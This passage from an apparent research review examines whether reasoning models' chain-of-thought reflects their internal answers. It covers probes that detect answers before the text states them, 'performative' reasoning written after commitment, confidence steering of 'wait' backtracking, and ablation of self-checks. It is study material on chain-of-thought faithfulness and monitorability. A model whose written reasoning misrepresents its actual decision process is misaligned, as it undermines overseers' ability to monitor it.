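The linear probe's failure may be partly due to training. It used the settings that worked best for the attention probe, and settings matter a great deal. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, the attention probe scored only about 25.5%. The researchers also chose the settings and the best layer based on test results, so 87.98% is probably slightly too high.

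Pooling also makes a steady probe reading harder to interpret. If the probe detects B in the second sentence of a trace, it can still give that sentence most of the weight thirty sentences later. Its confidence in B then shows only that nothing since has outweighed the early evidence, and the model may no longer favor B. Forced answering is a useful check because the model itself combines the earlier text.

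How much text the probe covers may matter too. Han and colleagues used a reader with a 64-token window on the distilled 7B version of R1. A quarter of the way through the model's MMLU-Redux traces, the reader recovered the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. On Qwen3-8B, a reader that covered the whole prefix predicted the final answer well above the baseline before the text had referred to any option letter. The two tests used different models as well as different windows, so they don't show which change made the difference.

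### Recall questions and multi-step questions

On MMLU-Redux, from the first step, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer, while the monitor matched it less often at first and then caught up. On GPQA Diamond, all three started with much lower agreement, which rose gradually.

To put a number on this contrast, Boppana and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each method against the position in the trace and smoothed the curves with a quadratic fit. They then computed a "performativity rate" from the slopes in successive 5% sections of the trace:

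rate = | average slope of the probe's curve − average slope of the monitor's curve |

Measured per whole trace, the average slope of a curve is simply its total rise from start to end. If the absolute value comes after the averaging, the rate is therefore the difference between two total rises. Here are three invented cases:

| Case | Probe, start to end | Monitor, start to end | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
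| The text discloses an early answer late | 75% to 97% | 30% to 95% | 0.43 |
| Both predictions improve together | 35% to 95% | 33% to 94% | 0.01 |
| The monitor stays 30 points behind | 60% to 90% | 30% to 60% | 0.00 |

A high rate means that the monitor had much more catching up to do. A rate near zero means that the two curves rose by the same amount, which could happen even with a large gap between them, as in the last case. The rate has to be read together with the curves themselves. The actual results were:

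| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate differs sharply between MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the rate on GPQA Diamond is still about half the rate on MMLU-Redux, so its answers seem to appear late in its text on the harder questions too. Its traces also have fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier.

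The monitor's "N/A" replies probably widen some of the gaps. The probe always picks a letter and will sometimes be right by luck, whereas "N/A" can't be right if it counts as a prediction. But the monitor had the same instructions on both benchmarks, so this can't easily explain why R1's rate was so much lower on one of them.

The probes may also introduce bias because the researchers trained them on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy there was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, and some of the drop could come from the transfer. Fine-tuning the probes on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference. Forced answering, which needs no training, gives nearly the same rate for R1, so the transfer can't account for much of R1's contrast between the two benchmarks.

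R1 was not purely guessing at the start of its reasoning on GPQA Diamond either. At that point, the probe, the forced answer, or both matched its final answer on 60% of the questions, compared with 44% expected from two independent random guesses.

Other results suggest that difficulty is only part of the explanation. In the study by Datta and colleagues, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens on the harder benchmarks still came after the last switch. The commitment boundary measured by Scalena and colleagues also depended more on model family than on task difficulty. However, they left out traces that were right from the start, which probably explain much of why MMLU-Redux differs.

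### Larger models settle sooner

A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory. Boppana and colleagues therefore repeated the MMLU-Redux analysis on four of the distilled versions of R1. The table gives the best probe's accuracy for each model, averaged over the whole trace.

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 55.4% |
| Distilled 7B | 64.5% |
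| Distilled 14B | 71.8% |
| Distilled 32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% |

The probe for the 1.5B model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and monitor was smaller in the distilled models, especially in the first half. R1 started with a larger gap, but its monitor caught up sooner.

This fits the idea that a model writes more performative text on questions it finds easy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. R1 differs from the distilled models in architecture and training as well as size. Probes could not read an answer from most layers of the 14B model, and the researchers suspect that the probes' training was unstable. They left out GPQA Diamond because it was too hard for the small models, so they did not test whether size matters on multi-step questions.

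In the 14B and 32B models, the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half of the trace, even though the final answer should have been getting easier to predict. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may reflect whatever the model is calculating at that moment. Wang and Zhu got intermediate values from forced answers, which would fit this explanation.

### Easy arithmetic that still needs its steps

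Hard exam questions also tend to require intermediate results, but simple arithmetic problems can require them and still be easy. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?" after showing them three worked examples. The models solved nearly all the problems, writing out the steps in a fixed format. For the problem above, they copied both equations, stated that B is 5, repeated the first equation, replaced B with 5, and stated that A is 6.

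Every problem of one type had the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each token position and layer. A single token is enough for each probe because its position always corresponds to the same point in the calculation, which isn't true of a free-form trace.

A value counted as readable when a probe could predict it with more than 90% accuracy. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on two-step and three-step problems.

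| Problem | Value | Best accuracy before the written steps | First readable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 50.5% | B=5 |
| | A | 17.9% | A=6 |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 50.6% | C=3 |
| | B | 22.6% | B=5 |
| | A | 18.1% | A=6 |

Each value became readable in the equation that states it, and the final answer came last. The same happened in all nine models on the two-step problem. Before the written steps, no probe predicted A correctly more than 26% of the time. Several scored exactly 17.8%, probably the score for always choosing the most common digit.

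When a value becomes readable, the probe could just be detecting the digit the model is about to write. The low accuracy before then is better evidence that the models hadn't worked out the answer, although a linear probe could miss a value that the activations encode nonlinearly.

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, instead concluded that the model solves single steps in advance, because a probe could read B from the two-step problem with 99.7% accuracy before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything. The 2026 version tested the probe only on sums that weren't in its training data, and the accuracy fell to 50.5%. The earlier probe had probably memorized which sums go with which results. With the same change, accuracy for a value that the problem mentioned but didn't need fell from 99% to 44%. The researchers had interpreted the earlier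 results as showing that models calculate everything, but they now concluded that models skip what they don't need.

Kudo and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from another problem to see whether the final answer would change to that problem's answer. It often did when the replaced activations belonged to the later written steps. Replacing activations in the problem statement had little effect, but the model had to keep the original written steps in this test, so it could still take the values from them. In the 2024 version, replacing the activations for B in the problem statement changed the final answer every time if the model wrote its own steps but never if it had to keep the original ones, so the information from the problem statement reached the answer through the written steps.

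These were mostly ordinary instruction-following models copying a short format, which left no room for the long checks that reasoning models write. But their results help interpret the contrast between the two exam benchmarks, because the answers became readable late even though the problems were easy. When an answer becomes readable may therefore depend more on whether it requires intermediate results than on how difficult the question is.

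### Stopping when the probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues also used their probes to cut traces short. They stopped each trace at the first point where the probe's confidence in any letter reached a threshold, and took that letter as the answer. The probes for R1 were well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. The summary by Boppana and colleagues gives these results for a threshold of 95%:

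| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

R1's apparent gain on GPQA Diamond is about one question out of 157. Lowering the threshold to 80% on that benchmark saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract mentions token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux, which must come from a threshold below 95%.

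Stopping early removes about twice as much text on MMLU-Redux, which matches the pattern in the performativity rates. But it also loses 3% to 5% of the correct answers on MMLU-Redux. According to the summary, it can be rational for a model to keep reasoning after it has become confident if only accuracy matters.

Confidence seems to be a better stopping signal than repetition. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that stopping a trace once its forced answers keep repeating mostly removed text that would have corrected the answer, because a forced answer can be a placeholder that repeats while the model is still reasoning. DEER, which stops based on the model's confidence at breaks in the reasoning, used 28% fewer tokens and lost as little as 0.3 points.

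### A trace that never moves and one that turns

On an MMLU-Redux question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave option B more than 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. By this measure, R1 wrote the whole trace after committing to an answer, although the trace reads like someone weighing the options.

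Another question asks what the command "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3, given a tuple (a fixed list of items) that begins with 'abcd'. The command prints the first item in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3, where "print" requires parentheses. The probe favored B, the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 began to consider the difference between the two versions. It corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changed to C at around the same time.

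This is a sustained latent flip that a reader could see. It happened on the supposedly easier benchmark, so a reader can't tell from the benchmark's name alone whether the text will follow the latent answer. It also shows the risk of stopping early, since a threshold of 90% could have ended the trace while B was still the probe's top answer.

### Do turns in the text go with changes of answer?

Boppana and colleagues chose those two traces as illustrations. To see what was typical, they had Gemini mark backtracking (correcting an earlier step), realizations, and reconsiderations in the text. They told it to flag only genuine changes of course, so the counts probably leave out many casual uses of "wait".

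They then separated the traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These were 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces. The table gives the number of marked turns per step.

| Kind of turn | R1, always above 90% | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always above 90% | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
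| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

For both models, marked turns were about twice as common in the less confident traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turns are genuine when they appear, but this twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in their abstract that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. R1 still produced a marked turn about once every 50 steps in traces where, according to the probe, its answer was never in doubt.

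R1's average of 0.038 marked turns per step across all of these traces implies that its highly confident traces contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the turns. The same estimate for GPT-OSS gives about 16% and 10%. Most turns therefore occurred in the less confident traces, but those traces also contained most of the steps.

The less confident group can also include traces without large shifts, such as one in which the probe's confidence rose smoothly from 85% to 99%. A hard question could both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write more reconsiderations, even if none of them coincided with a change in the latent answer.

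A closer test checks whether turns and shifts occur near each other within a trace. The researchers defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the top answer from one step to the next, and compared the ten steps after a shift with other ten-step stretches.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between shifts and reconsiderations. They tried thresholds from 2 to 50 points and windows from 1 to 100 steps, and the pattern changed considerably with both. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift, and GPT-OSS reconsidered in 59% of the stretches after a shift and 35% of the others. On GPQA Diamond, R1 showed no clear link, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a shift. Reconsiderations by R1 did little to predict a shift soon afterwards, while those by GPT-OSS did predict one at some settings.

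Long windows are uninformative because most would contain a turn by chance. At R1's average rate, randomly placed turns would appear in about 32% of ten-step windows and 98% of hundred-step windows. Short windows can mislead because a probe that pools the whole trace may register a change only after several steps of new evidence, so it could appear to follow the text even if the model's answer had changed first. Comparing windows within the same trace would at least remove the effect of question difficulty, and forcing the model to answer at the same steps would show whether the probe was late.

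## Repeating one answer with "wait" in between: what confidence has to do with it

Boppana and colleagues found that R1 sometimes reconsidered even in traces where a probe gave its final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. A similar pattern appears in the text when a model states an answer, writes "wait", checks its work and states the same answer again. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the model's confidence controls when this repetition stops.

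The experiment used three reasoning models: Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and the distilled 32B version of R1. Each model answered questions from three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, AIME 2026 and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), with four traces per question.

### Counting answer proposals

An answer proposal is a sentence that reaches an answer and could plausibly end the model's reasoning. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Let me make sure 12 is correct" and "Maybe the answer is 12" do not.

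For mathematics, a language model listed every distinct answer proposed in a trace, a program tagged the sentences containing one of those answers, and the language model then picked out the sentences that proposed an answer. For multiple choice, the program tagged sentences containing an option letter. To check the results, the researchers labeled 60 Olmo traces themselves. In mathematics, about 91% of the sentences the model picked were real proposals, and it found 79% of the proposals the researchers had marked. In multiple choice, the figures were 87% and 91%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers refined the model's instructions on the same traces.

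In the table, a mid-trace proposal is any proposal except the last, and the backtracking words are "wait", "but", "however", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe" and "another".

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Proposals per such trace | Backtracking word right after a mid-trace proposal | Right after the final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
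| Distilled 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

The contrast between the last two columns results partly from how final proposals are defined. A model that writes "wait" after a proposal will usually propose an answer again, so the earlier proposal no longer counts as final. Some repeats also involve no check, because two consecutive sentences that both state the answer count as two proposals.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found similar repetition in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They looked at the text between each candidate answer and the next. In over 90% of cases, the second candidate repeated the first or both were correct.

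The latent answer may have changed even if the trace contains only one distinct written answer. The count leaves out hedged guesses, so a trace in which the model considers "maybe it's B" and rejects it can still count as having one answer. The latent answer may also have changed before the first proposal, or changed and then changed back between two proposals.

When a trace proposes an answer, the text is probably a good guide to the model's internal answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues cut traces off at a candidate answer, ended the reasoning there and let the model reply. The reply differed from the candidate in less than 0.5% of traces. But they had selected only traces that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times, and agreement is most likely in those traces.

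### Building the confidence direction

To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues stopped the trace after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then read the model's probability for each digit and took the average:

stated confidence = the sum of d × P(d) over the digits d from 0 to 9

If a model gives 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, for example, its stated confidence is 7.1.

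They split the proposals at the median into high and low confidence, sampled 100 of each, and recorded the activations at the last token of the added sentence. The confidence direction is the average activation for the high-confidence proposals minus the average for the low-confidence ones, the same kind of difference that Cox and colleagues used for "yes" and "no".

To steer the model, they added this direction to the activations at one layer, scaled by a strength α. A positive α pushes the model toward high confidence, and a negative α toward low confidence. At α = 1, the push is as large as a typical activation.

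The direction does not seem to depend on the digits. When the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", the proposals came out in nearly the same order. Directions computed from different benchmarks also pointed almost the same way.

For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activations at mid-trace proposals from the average at final proposals. They took these activations from the last token of each proposal, without asking the model about confidence.

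### Steering the next word and the stated confidence

The first test steered a single token at the end of each of 500 proposals, half mid-trace and half final. The table shows the change in the probability that the next token is a backtracking word, in percentage points, and the change in stated confidence on the 0-to-9 scale. In each cell, the first number is for negative steering and the second for positive.

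| Model | Direction | Backtracking word | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36, −22 | −3.5, +1.2 |
| | Commitment | +26, −30 | −0.5, +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | +42, −22 | −3.3, +1.0 |
| | Commitment | +40, −24 | −0.6, +0.6 |
| Distilled 32B | Confidence | +40, −34 | −5.2, +0.9 |
| | Commitment | +43, −38 | −0.3, +0.3 |

The researchers built the confidence direction without information about what the model wrote next, but it changed the chance of "wait" about as much as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction barely changed the model's stated confidence.

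The paper does not report the effect of pushing in a random direction by the same amount, an important omission for such a large push. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, because the effect depended on the sign of the push. In Olmo, pushing toward low confidence made backtracking more likely after both mid-trace and final proposals, and pushing toward high confidence made it less likely. The reported effects are probably slightly too large, because the researchers computed a direction from each benchmark and reported the one that did best on the test proposals.

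Changing the wording affected the next word much less than steering did. Where a model proposed an answer mid-trace before a backtracking word, the researchers replaced the proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer. The chance of a backtracking word rose by one point in Olmo and Qwen and fell by six in the distilled model, whereas steering lowered it by 48 to 71 points. Adding a confident sentence after the original proposal worked better than replacing it, and made the model more likely to end its reasoning within 128 tokens than steering did. But adding a neutral sentence had about 40% to 70% of that effect, so much of it may have come from restating the answer.

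### Why the one-way effect matters

A skeptic could say that the confidence direction only controls whether the model writes "wait". For instance, the model might base its stated confidence on whether it was about to backtrack. The direction would then separate proposals followed by "wait" from the others, and its effect on backtracking would be unsurprising.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by building a third direction from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word such as "wait". This direction changed that probability more than either of the other two did, but its effect on stated confidence was only 9% to 18% as large as the confidence direction's. Changing how likely the model is to write "wait" therefore has little effect on its stated confidence, while the confidence direction changes both. The simplest explanation is that some internal state affects both the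 stated number and whether the model keeps checking.

The logit lens also suggests that the two main directions represent different things. In Olmo, the low end of the confidence direction gave words such as "questionable" and "uncertain", and the high end gave "flawless" and "perfected". The low end of the commitment direction gave "However" and "But", and the top token at the high end was the start of the marker that closes the reasoning.

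One weakness of this comparison is that a direction that mainly promotes "However" or the closing marker can have little effect when the next token must be a digit. The direction didn't change the stated confidence, which shows that it doesn't represent confidence, but a decision to stop could still influence confidence.

The direction might reflect position in the trace rather than confidence, since models tend to state higher confidence later on. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

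### Fewer checks, usually the same answer

In a longer test, Cheng and colleagues continued the traces from each proposal and steered every new token. The table shows the average change after mid-trace proposals, except in the last column, which covers all proposals and is in percentage points.

| Model | α | Tokens | Further proposals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
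| | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Distilled 32B | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

The more confident a model was, the fewer proposals it repeated. The small changes in accuracy are partly due to selection, because the researchers picked the best strength for each model from the same results. At α = −0.5, Qwen's accuracy fell by 41 points and its traces grew by almost 20,000 tokens after mid-trace proposals.

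Some of the suppressed checks would have led the model to the right answer. On questions for which the model had also proposed the right answer in some trace, the distilled model recovered from a wrong proposal in 17% of continuations without steering and 14% with α = +0.5. The share of continuations that kept the wrong answer rose from 72% to 80%.

Steering from the beginning of the trace was riskier. With α = 0.1, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo's average accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering limited the accuracy drop to 0.7 points but roughly halved the reduction in length.

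In one example, Olmo had settled on 107 for an AIME problem. Without steering, it proposed 107 but then doubted it, writing that the answer might be smaller since this was an olympiad problem. With steering, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, then ended its reasoning.

### One answer, rising confidence

These results suggest how a trace could express real uncertainty without a change of answer. Suppose a model proposes 21 four times, with the probability of 21 at 60%, 75%, 88% and 97%, and writes "wait" after each of the first three proposals. 21 is always the top answer, so there is no latent flip. If commitment only requires 21 to be the top answer, the commitment point comes no later than the first proposal. If it requires 21 to have a probability of at least 90%, the commitment point is the fourth proposal. The first "wait" comes when there is still a 40% chance of another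 answer, so it matches real uncertainty.

In the shop example, by contrast, the probability of the top answer was above 90% from the first step of the doubting trace. A reader could not distinguish the two cases from the words alone.

The evidence for this reading comes mostly from steering. In ordinary traces, stated confidence was only weakly related to stopping. Across about 67,000 proposals, its rank correlation with a proposal being final was 0.15, or 0.22 when compared only within the same trace. Because final proposals are rare, even a perfect measure could not have exceeded about 0.6. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the overall correlation was 0.01. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, remarking on how much time they have already spent.

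Reading the activations along the confidence direction gave a stronger relationship in two of the models. On the test proposals, the reading's correlation with whether the reasoning was about to end was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, but zero for the distilled model. In the distilled model, it still had a correlation of −0.46 with the probability that the next word was a backtracking word. Both can be true if mid-trace proposals without a backtracking word score higher than final ones.

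A gradual rise in stated confidence over several proposals also seems to be in some tension with the forced answers of Scalena and colleagues, in which confidence usually rose in one large step and then stayed high while the model continued to hedge. But a forced answer measures how strongly the model favors writing a particular answer, while stated confidence is the model's assessment of an answer it has already written. The first could be near 100% while the second is still rising. Measuring both at the same proposals would show whether this happens.

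It is also unclear what stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions without reasoning and rate their confidence. The models later decided whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. The ratings usually predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The models' probabilities for the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. The ratings showed a similar pattern in four reasoning models.

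Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit. That would make it less surprising that a direction built from stated confidence also controls stopping. "Wait" would then be a sign that the model is not ready to stop, which is weaker than a sign that its answer may be wrong. The low correlations in ordinary traces suggest that readiness to give a user an answer also differs somewhat from readiness to stop reasoning.

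Steering has also linked confidence to behavior outside reasoning traces. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) built a confidence direction for Gemma 3 27B, using only questions the model had answered correctly so that the direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The model abstained less when pushed toward high confidence and more when pushed toward low confidence. The largest push was about 6% of the size of a typical activation, far smaller than in the one-token tests by Cheng and colleagues, so such effects do not always require an extreme intervention.

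### "Wait" before and after the jump

Researchers can use forced answers to check whether a "wait" comes before or after the answer has settled. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each one. They located the largest jump in this probability by comparing the average of the four readings before each point with the average of the four after it. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

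The labels depend only on position, but the wording often matches them. Before the jump, a model may write "Wait, but actually" and try another approach. After it, a typical phrase is "Wait, but let me double-check".

The study compared the distilled 32B version of R1, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which has the same base architecture but learned to reason from only about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the distilled R1 before the jump, and about as often after it. But in the distilled R1, a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a very large rise in the probability of the correct answer. A model can apparently learn to write "wait" without making the same progress afterwards.

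The distilled R1 is one of the three models Cheng and colleagues tested. The model needs an answer before it can propose one, so many of the "waits" between its repeated proposals probably come after the jump and are "recalls" in this sense. The model may still not be fully confident then, since the jump marks only the largest rise and does not measure stated confidence.

Hwang and colleagues also found that "wait" was more common when the answer was wrong. At the start of a paragraph, the distilled R1 gave it an average probability of 26% in incorrect traces and 15% in correct ones. They combined the probabilities of several such words into a score, which had correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 with the models' stated confidence. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because, judging by the reported rank correlations, they may rest on only five or six data points per model.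 Confidence computed from the models' token probabilities correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.53 to 0.72. Hard questions could explain part of the pattern, since they would produce more errors, lower confidence and more uses of "wait".

A model's uncertainty about its next word is different from uncertainty about its answer. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reflections that only affirm the reasoning before them, including some written after the correct answer. In a qualitative analysis, the model was less confident in the first word of these reflections than in the first word of others. It may have been uncertain about whether to check again, even if it was confident in the answer.

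### Features behind the word

Confidence is probably not the only thing that leads to "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the activations just before the word in the Llama-based 8B distillation of R1. They trained a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two models into a common set of features, on this model and its base model. For each of the 32,768 features, they estimated how much it raised or lowered the probability of "wait", then studied the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

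They steered each feature at ten strengths while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Many of the features that promote "wait" just made the model repeat the word, although one made it recall loosely related facts. The features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects, making the model go back to the beginning of the problem, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer, depending on the feature. Steering one of them in the opposite direction made the model reopen the question and check again.

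So the model's state before "wait" is related to several kinds of reasoning, and pushing the model away from the word can increase doubt. Counting "waits" would miss this doubt and would also treat a restart and a quick check as the same event.

The evidence is exploratory. Most of it comes from strong steering on one prompt, some of which produced broken text such as endless variations on "I don't know". Troitskii and colleagues also steered four features at the start of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth. All four made the typical solution 21% to 45% longer.

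Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same distilled model and found that part of the mechanism existed before the model was trained on reasoning. A direction computed from the base model's activations caused backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model. They infer that training connected an existing representation to a new behavior, and suspect several such directions work together. One of them could be similar to the confidence direction, but Cheng and colleagues studied other models, so the two results can't be matched directly.

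## Removing or altering self-checks: when backtracking does any work

A model's latent answer may stay the same while its text doubts and checks, but the checking could still have been useful. Researchers have tested this by altering checks, by prompting models to reconsider, and by banning words such as "wait". The results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What would test it |
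|---|---|
| The phrase is unnecessary | Stop the model from writing "wait" and compare its accuracy |
| The check is unnecessary | Alter or remove the check itself and see whether the answer changes |
| The latent answer did not change | Read the answer before and after the check in the original trace |

A model that can't write "wait" may still check its work, so the word can be unnecessary even when the check is needed. A check that confirms a right answer leaves the latent answer unchanged, even if it would have overturned a wrong one.

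### Scoring a step by damaging it

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each sentence of a trace affects the answer. They alter a sentence by changing its numbers by up to three in either direction, or delete it if it has no numbers. They then force an answer right after it and record the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. They do this once with the earlier text intact (C) and once with the numbers in that text altered too (C′):

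necessity = P(answer | C, step) − P(answer | C, altered step)

sufficiency = P(answer | C′, step) − P(answer | C′, altered step)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

For a self-check, sufficiency is the more informative part. A check that agrees with a correct solution has little to add, but a check that the model relies on should help when the solution contains errors. Here are three invented cases:

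| Step | Nothing altered | Step altered | Earlier text altered | Both altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check the model uses | 99% | 97% | 45% | 5% | 0.21 |
| A check the model ignores | 99% | 99% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| An early result needed later | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The last case is a weakness of the method. The method forces an answer right after the step, so an early result can score zero just because the model is still far from an answer. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average and why most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

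Zhao and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, mainly on mathematics. They call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of half a percentage point. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare. For the distilled 7B version of R1 on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

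Some self-checks scored close to zero. In one trace, a model worked out that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and got 4.14 again with more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. The paper sorts its low-scoring steps by type, but it doesn't report how often checks score low compared with other steps.

The score may also be too low for checks that take several sentences. When the researchers alter the text before the last sentence of a check, they also alter the check's earlier sentences, so the last sentence alone has to outweigh all the altered text.

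*Thought Anchors* instead used resampling, regenerating traces from each sentence, and found that sentences managing uncertainty were among the most influential, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). This is compatible with the forced-answering result, because a sentence such as "that can't be right" affects the answer mostly through the text that follows it, and forced answering cuts that text off.

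Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps from finished traces and had the model answer from what was left. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly as they removed the highest-scoring ones. Part of this difference is expected if the high-scoring steps include the sentence that states the answer, since the model could copy it.

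A training experiment avoids that problem, because the model had to write new traces. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still got 88% on MATH, with 488 tokens per problem instead of 732. That is a reduction of one third, not the 66% the paper reports, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained. On the easier GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Many of the deleted steps were therefore unnecessary, though the experiment doesn't separate checks from other steps.

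### Making a model use a check it had ignored

The researchers then tried to control whether a model uses a step. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activations of steps that scored zero from those of steps that scored at least 0.9. Adding this direction to an altered step that the model had ignored should make the model follow the error, and subtracting it from an altered step that had misled the model should restore the right answer.

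The table shows how often each change happened on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. In each cell, the first number is for this direction and the second is for a random direction of the same size.

| Model | Right to wrong (adding) | Wrong to right (subtracting) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.0%, 4.0% | 55.7%, 26.9% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 17.6%, 3.5% | 35.3%, 20.6% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 35.7%, 4.5% | 54.5%, 45.5% |

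These figures all come from whichever layer worked best. Adding the direction had a much larger effect than adding a random one, but the test counted any wrong answer, not only the one the altered step implied. The evidence from subtracting the direction is weaker. Random directions often restored the right answer too, presumably because any disturbance can make a misleading step less effective.

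Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to self-checks. They chose traces in which a correct check followed errors, but the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check produced the right answer in about 51% of cases at best. These checks contained enough information to correct the answer. Some of the 51% could again be due to disturbance, since the paper reports no random-direction comparison for this test. The errors were also planted, and a model may respond differently to its own mistakes.

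### Few changes of method in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied checks that lead to a new approach. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, and tested each model on MATH-500 every 50 training steps. They also trained and tested the smallest model on cryptic crosswords and on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. Altogether they collected more than a million traces.

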